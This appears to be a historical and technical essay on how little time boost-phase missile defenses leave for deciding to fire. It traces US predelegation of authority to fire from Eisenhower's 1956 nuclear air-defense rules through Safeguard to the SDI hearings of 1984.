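# Automatic Firing of Boost-Phase Missile Defenses and the Delegation of Authority to Fire

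## Why a boost-phase defense leaves so little time to decide

Boost-phase missile defense means destroying a ballistic missile while its main engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's boost phase lasts at most about five minutes, and engineers could build missiles that complete it in about one. Under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that followed a March 1983 speech by President Ronald Reagan and ran until 1993, the United States planned to attack Soviet missiles during this phase with weapons in orbit. Golden Dome, the US missile defense program of 2025 and 2026, has revived the idea. Critics of SDI asked early on whether a president, or anyone else, could decide to fire so quickly, and what would happen if nobody could.

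The problem of firing before the president can answer is older than SDI. When the United States gave its air defenses nuclear warheads in the 1950s, it had to decide in advance which officers could use them if time ran out. Delegation means passing the right to fire down to a lower commander. Advance authority is permission that a president gives before a crisis, to take effect when stated conditions arise. Boost-phase defense leaves much less time to use these arrangements, and it relies on computers for nearly everything before and after the decision.

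### The first minutes of flight

A long-range missile flies in four phases. In the boost phase, its rocket stages lift the payload and bring it up to speed. This takes from tens to hundreds of seconds, according to *SDI* (1988), a technical review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology at the time. In the post-boost phase, a small guided stage called the post-boost vehicle, or "bus", releases the warheads and decoys one by one over tens of seconds to tens of minutes. These coast through space for about 20 minutes in the midcourse phase. Reentry, the fall back through the atmosphere, takes the last 30 to 60 seconds.

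*Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense* (Wilkening, 2004) gives several reasons for intercepting a missile during its boost phase. A burning rocket is easy to detect and track, and it is relatively fragile because its engines' thrust already puts its body under heavy load. One hit can destroy all the warheads and decoys, and countermeasures are harder to devise than in midcourse. The Office of Technology Assessment put the infrared brightness of a missile's first stage at roughly a million watts per steradian (a measure of brightness in a given direction), compared with about 100 for a post-boost vehicle and 5 for a warhead.

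The Office also estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 Soviet missiles could release hundreds of thousands of decoys, and it concluded that a highly effective defense would have to stop a substantial share of the missiles before that happened. A defense therefore gains the most in the boost phase, when it has the least time to act. The weapon also has to be close by when the missile rises. *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Williams and Dahlgren 2022), a review for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that only weapons in space could get close enough to launch sites deep inside Russia or China. The usual candidate is the space-based interceptor, a small rocket that rides on a satellite and destroys a missile by hitting it.

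The engines of liquid-fuel missiles, which made up much of the Soviet force in the 1980s, burn longer than those of solid-fuel missiles. Williams and Dahlgren compared eleven studies and found that they assumed burn times of 240 to 300 seconds for liquid-fuel intercontinental missiles. A 1985 study, from the SDI years, assumed 240. For solid-fuel missiles, the studies assumed 170 to 180 seconds. The American MX, a solid-fuel missile with ten warheads, burned for about three minutes.

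### From ignition to impact

A liquid-fuel missile might burn for 240 seconds, but a satellite may not detect it at ignition because cloud can hide the plume. Studies that assume the worst cloud cover put detection at an altitude of about 7 km. In the studies that Williams and Dahlgren compared, a liquid-fuel missile takes 39 to 45 seconds to reach that altitude. A solid-fuel missile accelerates faster and takes only 30 to 32 seconds, which makes up for a little of the time lost to its shorter burn. Radar on an aircraft could detect the launch perhaps 10 to 15 seconds earlier, but only if the aircraft is close enough that the curve of the Earth does not hide the missile.

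A single bright spot is weak evidence of a launch. In a simplified detection procedure that the Office of Technology Assessment wrote as an example, the computer flags a launch only when a sufficiently bright source appears in the same region on three consecutive scans. Waiting for repeated scans protects against false activation, in which the defense fires when no attack is under way, but it delays detection by seconds.

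The defense must next track the missile to predict its path, because the interceptor has to aim at the point where the missile will be when the interceptor arrives. Most estimates of this delay fall between 5 and 30 seconds. Tracking is difficult partly because a missile first climbs almost straight up. In a Congressional Budget Office analysis that Williams and Dahlgren cite, the model missile was only 0.6 km downrange after 30 seconds, so a satellite that cannot resolve distances that small could not yet establish a track. A defense can fire sooner on a rougher prediction, but it then needs interceptors with more fuel for changing course, or several interceptors for each missile.

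By about the 60-second mark, the defense has a usable track but may still be unable to predict where the missiles are headed. The first system that SDI's managers proposed could not have predicted the Soviet missiles' targets at this stage. An official asked for approval then could learn how many missiles had been launched, from which sites and of what type, but would have to infer the rest.

The battle management system, the computing and communications that track targets and pass orders, assigns weapons to targets. In a hypothetical sequence from the Office of Technology Assessment, the computers work out which satellites are in range or soon will be, pick a missile to attack, assign two interceptors to it and order a quick check of both. The satellite opens a launch tube, ejects the interceptor, points it and ignites the motor. The Office thought that 5 to 10 seconds might pass between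 a sensor's observation and the order to fire, a figure that includes machine processing but no human deliberation.

The same sequence includes an example of how the authorization might work. If three or more missiles rise within one minute, the computers launch interceptors on detecting the fourth. The Office offered this as an illustration, not as SDI policy. In general, it said, firing would follow direction from higher authority if that was available, and a prior authorization if it was not.

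The interceptor must reach the missile in whatever remains of the 240 seconds. Because the missile keeps accelerating, the battle management system sends the interceptor corrections in flight. In the last few seconds the interceptor's own sensor takes over, and the interceptor must hit the relatively cool missile body rather than the hot exhaust behind it. It must also hit before the engines stop, since the final seconds of thrust supply much of the speed that carries the warheads to the United States. Wilkening notes that if the hit comes several seconds before then, the debris lands well short of the target, though it may still fall on another country's territory. Planners cannot time the hit very precisely, because differences in a missile's heading and thrust can shift its burn time by up to 30 seconds.

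### What a minute of deliberation costs

These steps reduce to a simple sum:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − detection and tracking time − decision time)

Reach is the greatest distance from which an interceptor can still arrive before the target missile's engines stop. Decision time is the number of seconds a person has to decide whether to fire. The illustrative example below assumes an interceptor speed of 6 km/s and allows 60 seconds for detection and tracking throughout. The Office of Technology Assessment considered speeds of 5 to 8 km/s practical for space-based rockets of about 100 kg or less.

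| Burn time | Reach, no decision time | Reach, 30 seconds to decide | Reach, 60 seconds to decide | Satellites needed with 60 seconds, against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 1,080 km | 900 km | 720 km | 2.25 times as many |
| 180 s | 720 km | 540 km | 360 km | 4 times as many |
| 120 s | 360 km | 180 km | 0 km | no number is enough |

The last column follows from geometry. A satellite in low orbit does not stay over a missile field, so a defense needs enough satellites that one is always within reach. Each covers a circle whose area grows with the square of its reach, so the number needed is roughly proportional to one over the reach squared. With a reach of 1,080 km, about 140 such circles equal the surface area of the Earth, and with 720 km, about 313 do. A real constellation would need a different number, since circles overlap and designers can choose orbits that favor the latitudes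 of the missile fields, but the ratio between the two figures is still useful. Taking sixty seconds to decide multiplies the number of satellites needed by 2.25 against the slower missile and by four against the faster one. Allowing only 45 seconds for detection and tracking, which is more realistic for a solid-fuel missile, lowers the second factor to about 3.2.

Much more detailed calculations by the Office of Technology Assessment show the same trend. The office estimated the mass of a constellation that could reach each of 1,400 Soviet missiles before burnout, using what it considered a realistic interceptor. The constellation would have a mass of 5.3 million kg for burn times like those of the Soviet missiles then in service, and 29 million kg, about 5.5 times as much, for a burn of 160 seconds. The formula gives a factor of 5.8 if the missiles in service burned for 300 seconds, but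 this is only a loose check because the office kept many of its assumptions classified. SDI's managers were not proposing to cover every missile.

*Reduction in coverage of KEW (kinetic energy weapons) boost-phase-intercept system*, a report on a modeling study from 1985 and 1986, treats a shorter missile burn and a longer "commitment delay" as causes of the same loss of coverage. The remedies it considers include faster interceptors and lower orbits. Faster interceptors are expensive because the fuel a rocket needs rises roughly exponentially with the speed it has to reach. The American Physical Society's *BPI Executive Summary and Findings* concluded that boost-phase defense depends on the missile's burn time and the interceptor's speed. The society's 2025 report, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, has a section on "the reach-versus-time challenge".

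The same arithmetic applies to interceptors that are not based in space. Williams and Dahlgren simulated an interceptor that averages 4 km/s and is launched from an aircraft at 15,000 meters against a North Korean missile. They tested delays of 75, 50 and 30 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. Each reduction enlarged the part of North America that the defense could protect, and shorter delays left time for a second shot if the first one missed.

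The formula omits several factors, most of which leave even less time to decide. An interceptor needs time to accelerate. At the 10 to 20 g that the Office of Technology Assessment gave for rockets of this kind, reaching 6 km/s takes 30 to 60 seconds and shortens the interceptor's reach by about 90 to 185 km, the same loss as from another 15 to 30 seconds of delay. If the satellite flies 300 km above the point of impact, the interceptor also uses part of its reach to cover the vertical distance. Allowing 60 seconds for a decision then takes 2.5 times as many satellites for the slower missile, rather than 2.25, and nearly 11 times as many for the faster one, rather than 4. The signal travels quickly, but bringing the official to the line and explaining what the sensors have found adds further delay.

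The example also involves only one missile. If hundreds rise together, the defense needs as many working interceptors within reach as there are missiles to stop. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a defense working only in the boost phase would need about 26,000 interceptors in orbit to destroy 85 percent of the warheads on 1,400 missiles. The estimate fell to about 17,000 if the defense could also attack post-boost vehicles.

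Two things could give the official more time to decide. If the first detection alerts the official, they can deliberate during tracking and gain about 15 seconds, though they would be thinking before the missile's path is clear. A defense may also accept a later hit. Some studies count interceptions up to about 100 seconds after burnout as still useful, though the benefit shrinks as warheads and decoys separate. Accepting a later hit extends the deadline for the decision by less than the deadline for the hit, because interceptors meant for post-boost vehicles would mostly have to launch during the boost phase anyway.

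### Faster missiles and faster weapons

A Soviet designer applying the same formula would shorten the burn to leave the defense less time. A fast-burn booster is a missile built to finish its boost phase in roughly one minute. The studies that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed found that burn times could be cut to about 120 seconds without significant loss of payload. A burn of 70 to 90 seconds would reduce the payload by about 10 to 20 percent, and some rocket experts thought 60 to 80 seconds feasible in the twenty-first century. With the 60 seconds for detection and tracking used above, an 80-second burn leaves 20 seconds in all, during which an interceptor at 6 km/s covers 120 km. Such a missile would also burn out inside the atmosphere, where an interceptor designed for space could not follow it.

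SDI's managers answered that the post-boost vehicle has to leave the atmosphere before it can release light decoys, and that interceptors could attack it there. The Office of Technology Assessment was less confident, since the Soviets could speed up the release of warheads as well. It expected that a defense would eventually need lasers or other beam weapons.

Lasers change the sum because their "flight" takes almost no time. Over 2,000 km, light from the target to the sensor and a beam back to the target need about 13 milliseconds together. What replaces flight time is dwell time, the seconds for which the beam must stay on one spot to do its damage, plus the time to swing to the next missile:

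missiles destroyed per laser = (burn time − detection and tracking time − decision time) ÷ (dwell time + time to switch targets)

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a laser spends 3 seconds on each missile. Against missiles that burn for 240 seconds, one laser destroys 60 with no decision time and 40 with a 60-second decision. The decision therefore requires 1.5 times as many lasers, compared with 2.25 times as many interceptors. If the missiles burn for 180 seconds, one laser destroys 40 without the decision time and 20 with it, so the defense needs twice as many lasers. Against a single missile, an official could in principle deliberate until shortly before burnout.

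A large attack with fast-burn boosters takes away most of this extra time. With an 80-second burn, the laser has 20 seconds to fire, enough for six missiles, and a 20-second decision uses up all of it. Lasers would make it possible to hit such missiles but would leave little time to decide whether to fire. The Office judged that beam weapons for this task might be deployable between 2005 and 2015, and it called even those dates very optimistic.

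### Release, targets and automation

The timing limits how long a person can take to decide, but it does not determine which decision is left to that person. Later debates often confuse three questions: who may release the defense, who picks each target, and whether anyone has to act once an attack begins.

Release is the decision that lets a defense as a whole begin to fire. A president can keep this authority or delegate it to a commander or a crew. Delegation saves the time needed to reach and brief the president, while a human still decides. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the operators of an SDI system would probably need release authority, because there might not be time to consult their superiors.

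Picking targets requires engagement authority, the right to order a weapon to fire at a particular target. The Office saw very little room for people in this role, because a large attack could require hundreds or thousands of launches within minutes, too many for an operator to approve one at a time. It compared two designs for SDI's battle management. In both, a human authorized the release of weapons at the start of the battle, and one also let the human switch strategies during the fighting. Neither let a person choose which missile to hit. A president could therefore release the defense in person and leave every target to computers, so a promise of "human control" might refer only to the release.

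Automatic activation means that computers start the firing, with no human decision at that moment. Under the fourth-missile rule described above, a president could have approved the rule months earlier, so the authority to fire would come entirely from the president, but nobody would decide to fire on the day. A human is in the loop when the system cannot fire until a person approves, and the time that person takes to decide shortens the interceptors' reach. A human is on the loop when the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This does not shorten the reach, but the person has to recognize a mistake while the interceptors are already launching.

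Engineers can also move the human decision earlier. People can take minutes or hours to decide whether to put a defense on alert, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought an SDI system would probably run almost completely automatically once on alert. It pointed to Aegis, the Navy's ship defense system, which at its highest alert level responds to threats without human action and has to meet some of them within 15 seconds. But the person ordering the alert has to judge a crisis before any missile has been launched. The Office added that designers could not count on a warning, so a system would need some way to go from peacetime to battle in seconds. Without a warning, people would have only the few seconds after launch to decide whether to fire, unless someone had decided in advance.

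## 1956–1976: advance authority to fire nuclear air and missile defenses

American planners first faced this problem with bombers. In the 1950s, antiaircraft weapons had trouble hitting aircraft that flew high and fast, so planners turned to nuclear warheads, whose large blast would make up for poor aim. Until then, nobody could use a nuclear weapon without the president's explicit permission. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection that accompanies a book by the historian Christopher Bright, documents how that changed.

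### Eisenhower's authority for air defense

In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, urged President Dwight Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defense. The panel wanted to attack bombers far from their targets, as soon as warning systems identified them. It judged that the period after detection would be too short and hectic to get the president's approval, so it called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads." It saw little danger to people on the ground, because the warheads would be small and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that firing all of them would release about as much energy as one strategic weapon.

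The warheads could also arrive too late. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of finished warheads, and a practice alert in June 1955 showed that handing them to the military could take dangerously long, even without an attack to disrupt the work. The Department of Defense (1956) pressed Eisenhower to fix this, while noting that possession of a weapon implied no authority to use it. Under rules the commission shared with the department, the head of the Continental Air Defense Command could obtain the warheads by declaring an air defense alert. His declaration, unlike a notice of a general defense emergency, did not have to carry an authenticating code word.

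On April 18 or 19, 1956 (sources differ), Eisenhower approved an "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense," which let officers fire nuclear air defense weapons in certain emergencies without further permission. Detailed procedures followed in December. The Genie, a nuclear rocket for interceptor aircraft, entered service on January 1, 1957, and the Army's ground-launched Nike-Hercules missile came soon afterward. By 1961, air defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal.

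General Earle Partridge, who led the Continental Air Defense Command, described the arrangement to *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957. He said the president had approved the use of any weapon at the command's disposal "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system," and that nobody had to contact Washington first. He added that his officers would probably be on the phone when the weapon went off. The interview drew little notice until a *New York Times* reporter cited it in October 1958. The Pentagon then issued stricter rules against discussing the subject.

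The authority covered the air defense of the United States, its territories and its possessions, according to a declassified order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (State Department, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, about 1959). Defending allied territory required separate decisions. In October 1959 Secretary of State Herter and the secretary of defense asked Eisenhower to authorize the use of American nuclear weapons in the air defense of Britain, under rules that both governments would agree on (Herter 1959).

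The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that, at a meeting in December 1958, Eisenhower had little reservation about dispersing nuclear antiaircraft and antisubmarine weapons among the forces, but wanted a very careful review before dispersing more large ones. At the same meeting he questioned a broader draft set of instructions, which would let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons against other kinds of attack. He asked what a commander would do if a submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, and whether that would lead to strikes on land.

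Eisenhower approved the broader instructions in late 1959, with much tighter safeguards. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* (the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force) limited nuclear use to "grave necessity," when there was clearly no time for the president to decide. Commanders had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation," and it lapsed as soon as they could reach the president. Burr (2001) adds that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also opposed letting commanders pass the authority further down without his specific approval.

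It is less clear how far down the chain of command the air defense authority went. The order to the Atlantic commander left that authority unchanged, but in the released copy censors deleted the words after "the authority". Partridge's remarks suggest that his command as a whole held the authority.

### What later presidents kept

According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), President John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place. His aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a commander who faced a Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should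 decide to launch in response. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

Those instructions covered four situations, which Bundy (1964) summarized for Johnson that September in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Commanders could act against a nuclear attack through air or space, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack. They had to make every effort to reach him before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States or answering a major assault on American forces abroad. Bundy attributed the difference to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces.

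On September 16, 1964, Johnson said publicly in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons, in answer to Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent, who had raised the subject in the campaign. Bundy advised him to acknowledge that instructions existed for certain special contingencies, because the Seattle statement was inaccurate and left him open to a charge of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

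Johnson changed the rules for retaliation in October 1968, after his advisers warned that the old ones called for a full nuclear response even to a small or accidental attack. The advance authority to fire nuclear air defense weapons remained in place. Burr (2012) reports in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the Pentagon reminded commanders that year that this authority had been in force since 1956. Johnson had also agreed in 1964 to release American air defense warheads to Canadian forces in a surprise attack or a declared state of war.

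The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tested the air defense authority. The Air Force had no antiaircraft missiles in Florida, and General John Gerhart, who commanded the joint US-Canadian air defenses, sent a Nike-Hercules battalion there by train. The rules of engagement for the area allowed only high explosives. Gerhart cabled the Joint Chiefs to ask whether those rules overrode his standing authority to use nuclear weapons, noting that most Nike-Hercules units had no high-explosive warheads. The Chiefs insisted on non-nuclear weapons around Florida unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. An Army general in their war room then asked whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. Gerhart was mostly right, as 34 sites had two high-explosive warheads each. The battalion bound for Florida carried high explosives on all 72 of its missiles, but elsewhere a ban on nuclear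 use would have left most batteries with almost nothing to fire.

Even so, the Chiefs could change the rule during the crisis, and a commander could ask them what it meant. William Burr of the National Security Archive has called the defensive use that presidents allowed "almost automatic," but presidents delegated the authority to people, under written conditions. A person had to judge whether an aircraft was hostile and whether waiting for the president would make the attack impossible to stop. Computers already helped with the work. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) records that the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network linking warning and air defense, was largely complete by 1960. The network did not have the authority to fire. Under the fourth-missile rule that the Office of Technology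 Assessment later sketched for SDI, computers would decide whether the president's condition had been met.

Human judgment did not make the arrangement safe. McNamara feared that a person would misread events, and Bright suggests that air defense weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because the military had spread them so widely and officers could use them without asking permission. But bombers left some time for judgment. The headline over Partridge's interview referred to a two-hour warning.

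### Sentinel and Safeguard

Intercontinental missiles cut warning time to about half an hour. In 1967 the Johnson administration decided to deploy Sentinel, a light anti-missile system, and justified it mainly by a future Chinese threat. President Nixon announced in the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969) that he would modify it substantially. According to the National Security Archive, the new version, Safeguard, had essentially the same missions. Nixon's full plan called for 12 sites to protect American missile silos, defend the population against a small Chinese attack, and stop accidental launches from any source. An accidental launch would probably come without a preceding crisis, so a president would have no obvious occasion to authorize the defense to fire in advance.

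Safeguard had two nuclear interceptors, Spartan for intercepting warheads in space and Sprint for those that came close to their targets. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard described both to the National Security Council (1969) on March 5. Sprint had a two-kiloton warhead and a maximum range of 55 miles (about 90 km). The long-range radar could detect targets 1,500 to 2,000 miles (2,400 to 3,200 km) away. Spartan's warhead had a yield of four megatons, whereas the Killian panel had thought all its air defense warheads together would equal one strategic weapon. Packard nevertheless said fallout would not be a problem.

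Packard gave ranges rather than times, but the ranges allow a rough estimate. At 7 km/s, a typical speed for an intercontinental missile's warhead, a warhead takes about six to eight minutes to travel from the edge of the radar's view to the battery. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said the radar would need "a minute or two" to determine what an object was and where it was going. Suppose that Spartan averaged 2.5 km/s, a figure chosen only for illustration:

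time to decide = (radar range − intercept distance) ÷ warhead speed − identification time − intercept distance ÷ interceptor speed

The interceptor takes two minutes to meet the warhead 300 km from the battery, which leaves an official between one and about four minutes to decide. Meeting it at 600 km would protect a larger area, but the interceptor would take four minutes to get there, leaving the official about 70 seconds at best and no time at worst. A warhead at the same speed crosses Sprint's whole range in about 13 seconds, so any approval had to come before the warhead was within range.

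Safeguard's command center also received warnings from sensors outside the system, so a president who learned of the launch quickly could use much of the midcourse phase to decide.

Foster gave his estimate at an April 1970 hearing, recorded in the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970). He explained that the long-range radar would pass its track to a second radar at the missile site, which would launch the Spartan and guide it to the target. He mentioned no officer or president between the two steps, but he was describing equipment, so this is weak evidence about who would have had the authority to fire.

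In the 1969 Senate debate, Edmund Muskie, who opposed Safeguard, concentrated on whether the country needed the system and whether it would work. He said in the Congressional Record that much of the debate had revolved around whether the Soviet threat justified deployment, and that an "impressive array of scientific skepticism" had persuaded him that proceeding would be a mistake. It remains unclear what officials told senators that year about who would order the interceptors to fire, or how hard any senator pressed them on it.

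### How officers would have released Safeguard

According to *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, a chapter of the Bell Laboratories account of Safeguard, the president had to release the nuclear weapons before officers in the Continental Air Defense Command's operations center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, entered a coded "Nuclear Employment Authority" through special control units. The code reached the computer through its own hardware port. The software that transmitted it ran only when a message arrived at that port, while the center's other weapons tasks ran in regular cycles.

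The commander in the neighboring missile defense center could hold fire on all Spartans or inhibit the nuclear enabling. For a single target, he could hold fire, break off the engagement or force an interception. The names of these controls suggest that computers assigned interceptors to targets unless an officer stepped in. If so, this was a human-on-the-loop system once the president had released it.

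In 1956 Eisenhower gave officers advance authority to fire nuclear weapons at bombers, and they judged each attack. Under Safeguard's procedure, the president kept the decision to release the weapons, while computers probably did much of what followed. The president had a role in both cases because the warheads were nuclear. Most of SDI's proposed weapons had no nuclear warhead (the nuclear-pumped X-ray laser was an exception), so they would not automatically have required the president's approval.

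The Army took over the center's completed computer system in October 1974, and the only finished site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to deactivate it, and the Army withdrew it in February 1976 without ever having used the release procedure against a real attack.

Nobody has established whether a president could have authorized Safeguard's use in advance, as Eisenhower had done for air defense. The 1964 instructions already covered nuclear attack through space, so they might have covered Safeguard. But the record Burr assembled does not show whether Nixon kept or changed Johnson's instructions. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that some form of advance authority lasted at least through the late 1980s. Without advance authority, stopping one accidentally launched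 missile would have required finding the president, obtaining the release and entering the code within the missile's half-hour flight, or within a few minutes if Safeguard's own radar was the first to detect it.

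## 1983–1984: the first public questions about computers opening fire

Safeguard's officers could not fire until the president had released the nuclear warheads. On March 23, 1983, seven years after the Army withdrew that system, President Reagan proposed a far larger defense at the end of a televised address. He asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He expected the work to take years, probably decades, and did not say who would order the defense to fire.

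Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, drafted the passage while Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, looked over his shoulder, and Reagan reworked the draft by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012). Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that the secretaries of defense and state learned the full plan only in mid-March and that there was "no real policy debate." That left officials only days to ask how a president would command such a defense. The day after the speech, Senator Edward Kennedy attacked its "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes," which gave the program its nickname.

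### What the Fletcher study left to people

Reagan then ordered a study of the technology. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led more than 50 scientists and engineers, and the Department of Defense published an overview of their work, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, in April 1984. The team considered attacks ranging from fewer than 100 missiles to a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000, with over 30,000 warheads. It wanted several layers of defense, each attacking what the previous one had missed. If three layers each let through 10 percent of the warheads that reached them, 0.1 percent would get past all three, or 30 out of 30,000.

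That arithmetic depends on every layer firing in time. If one of the three is the boost-phase layer, and officials are still deliberating when the missiles' engines stop, only two layers remain and 300 warheads get through instead of 30. Decoys would probably make the real loss larger. The team thought a future missile might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying one early could be worth 100 or more later interceptions. It described the boost-phase layer as limited by short engagement times and a potentially large number of targets.

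The study proposed an efficient battle management system to address both limits. Each layer would be "semiautonomous," with its own computers, sensors, weapons and rules of engagement. As the battle changed, the system would repeatedly match weapons to targets by projecting the situation forward and choosing the course that did best on some measure, such as the number of targets destroyed. The overview does not give the speed this would require. As a rough estimate, if 3,000 missiles rose together and two minutes remained for firing, the system would have to assign weapons to 25 missiles every second. At that rate, people would have to put their judgment into the rules beforehand.

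The overview does mention a commander, who would have options in each phase depending on the threat and the time available. The system would also send its data to "authorities external to the defense system," who would judge whether hostilities were developing, set the level of alert and take "appropriate actions with respect to weapons release." This puts the decision to release weapons outside the computers. But the team did not say who the authorities were, or whether they would act before or during the missiles' ascent. The description would fit a president who gave authority months in advance as well as one who gave the order on the day.

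A panel under Brockway McMillan, a private consultant, handled battle management for the study. According to later critics, the panel's volume concluded that a credible defense would have to automate at least part of the decision to commit weapons. This is ambiguous, because "committing" weapons could mean choosing targets or releasing the defense to fire. The number of targets almost forces a defense to automate the choice of targets, but it does not require automating the release.

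The team was less confident about the software than about the machines that would run it. It expected on the order of 10 million lines of code, which would have to work "reliably, safely, and predictably." It said the tools for developing battle-management software would probably need ten to twenty years of research, but it judged that the necessary command and communications facilities would "in all likelihood" become available.

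Gerold Yonas, who had led the study's panel on beam weapons, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 1984. In his *Statement on the President's Strategic Defense Initiative*, he ranked battle-management computers and software second in a list of the program's main issues. He also told the senators that there was limited time to engage missiles in the boost phase. He therefore called for a weapon with a long range and a high rate of fire, but in that passage he did not discuss who would have to decide within that time.

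### The Tsongas and Biden exchange

The question of the president's role came up in April 1984 at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Keyworth appeared for the administration with Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Their best-known questioners were the Democrats Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware.

Writers on SDI have mostly retold the exchange for its joke. In the usual retelling, the officials explained that weapons aimed at rising missiles might have to fire so soon after launch that computers would trigger them. Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. Keyworth said he had not told him. Tsongas then suggested running R2-D2, the robot in the *Star Wars* films, for president in the 1990s, because at least he would be on line all the time.

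Biden worried that a mistake might lead the Soviet Union to launch a real attack. When he asked the witnesses to assume that the president made an error, Cooper answered that there might by then be technology to keep a president from making one. Biden replied that this had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the program.

The joke implied that the president would be excluded, but Keyworth admitted only that he had not told Reagan of any such exclusion. Cooper was talking about machines that did not exist. In the retelling, neither man promised that a person would approve the first shot.

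A third official, Donald Latham, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for command, control, communications and intelligence, was more specific at an Air Force Association symposium on April 26 and 27. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* (1984) quotes him on the problem of how to "activate a defense that is going to have to be almost automatic." To attack missiles in the boost phase, he said, the defense had to be activated within two to three minutes of their leaving the ground, and "you'd better make sure it isn't a friendly launch." The United States, the Soviet Union and others launched about 500 missiles a year, or roughly ten a week, and the Soviets had recently fired a large number from operational silos within a short period. Warning officers already had to assess all of these launches.

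Latham also said the operators must be able to stand the system down, and the magazine lists completely reliable interfaces between human operators and the space weapons among his requirements. This resembles a human on the loop. The word "almost" leaves some doubt, because Latham did not say which step would stay manual.

In Latham's description, the battle managers for the midcourse and terminal phases would each receive authority to engage. The boost-phase manager would watch the attack develop, then coordinate and conduct the engagement, but the magazine's account does not mention it receiving permission. A manager for the whole system would "exercise the doctrine of weapons release." Latham may have expected someone to decide on weapons release for the boost phase before the attack, or a reporter may have omitted a step when shortening a slide. Latham did not say whether these managers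 were officers, programs or both.

### What followed from the timing

The senators were on firm ground about the minutes. The earlier example of an interceptor flying at 6 km/s can test Latham's range of two to three minutes:

| Burn time of the missile | Reach if activated at 2 minutes | Reach if activated at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 720 km | 360 km |
| 180 s | 360 km | 0 km |

The two minutes consist of 60 seconds for detection and tracking, as in the earlier example, and 60 seconds for a decision. A third minute of delay halves the defense's reach against the slower missile, so covering the same launch sites takes about four times as many satellites. Against the faster missile, a third minute leaves no time to intercept. An official could therefore have a minute to decide if the system were designed around that minute, but the system would be expensive and the missiles would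 have to burn slowly. Reaching and briefing a president would have to fit into the same minute.

Tsongas's question applies only to the minutes after launch, because the president could have authorized fire beforehand, as Eisenhower did for nuclear air defense in 1956. Few people would say that Eisenhower therefore had no part in the decision.

Still, the comparison with 1956 can hide a difference that Tsongas had noticed. Eisenhower left the final judgment to officers, while a rule like the fourth-missile example would give it to computers. In April 1984, none of the officials said whether they had such a rule in mind.

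Cooper's suggestion was the most speculative part of the exchange, and it works badly as an answer to the timing problem. Suppose a lock allowed the defense to fire only when both the president and the computers judged that an attack was under way. It would stop a president who panicked with no missiles in the air. It would do little if the sensors mistook something else for an attack, because the president would be relying on the same sensors. The president's deliberation would also still delay firing and reduce the defense's reach. Avoiding that delay requires letting the computers fire alone, which prevents a presidential mistake only by taking the decision away from the president.

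Biden's fear that a mistaken firing could provoke a Soviet attack also concerned a system nobody had designed. The danger of such a firing would have depended on what the defense hit and what Soviet officers saw. But Biden did not need to prove that this was likely, because the officials wanted money to develop the defense, and it was fair to ask them how it would avoid firing by mistake.

The officials' best defense was that they did not yet know. Latham said that "very little" had been done on command and control for the midcourse phase "and certainly nothing on boost-phase." Only terminal defense had reasonably developed concepts, which came largely from Safeguard. That was a fair reason not to say which officer would hold the authority or how a lock might work, but a weaker reason not to discuss the time available, because the Soviet Union would choose how long its missiles burned and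 American research could not lengthen that time.

### How critics and supporters took it up

Scientists who attacked SDI that spring mostly argued that it could not work. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* reports that a nine-man group from the Union of Concerned Scientists had called the proposed shield "unattainable." The group argued that protecting the whole population depended on hitting missiles just after launch, and that the Soviets could shorten their missiles' burn time from an average of five minutes to as little as 40 seconds. If even 5 percent of Soviet missiles got through, it said, as many as 60 million Americans would die. The article does not discuss who would order the defense to fire.

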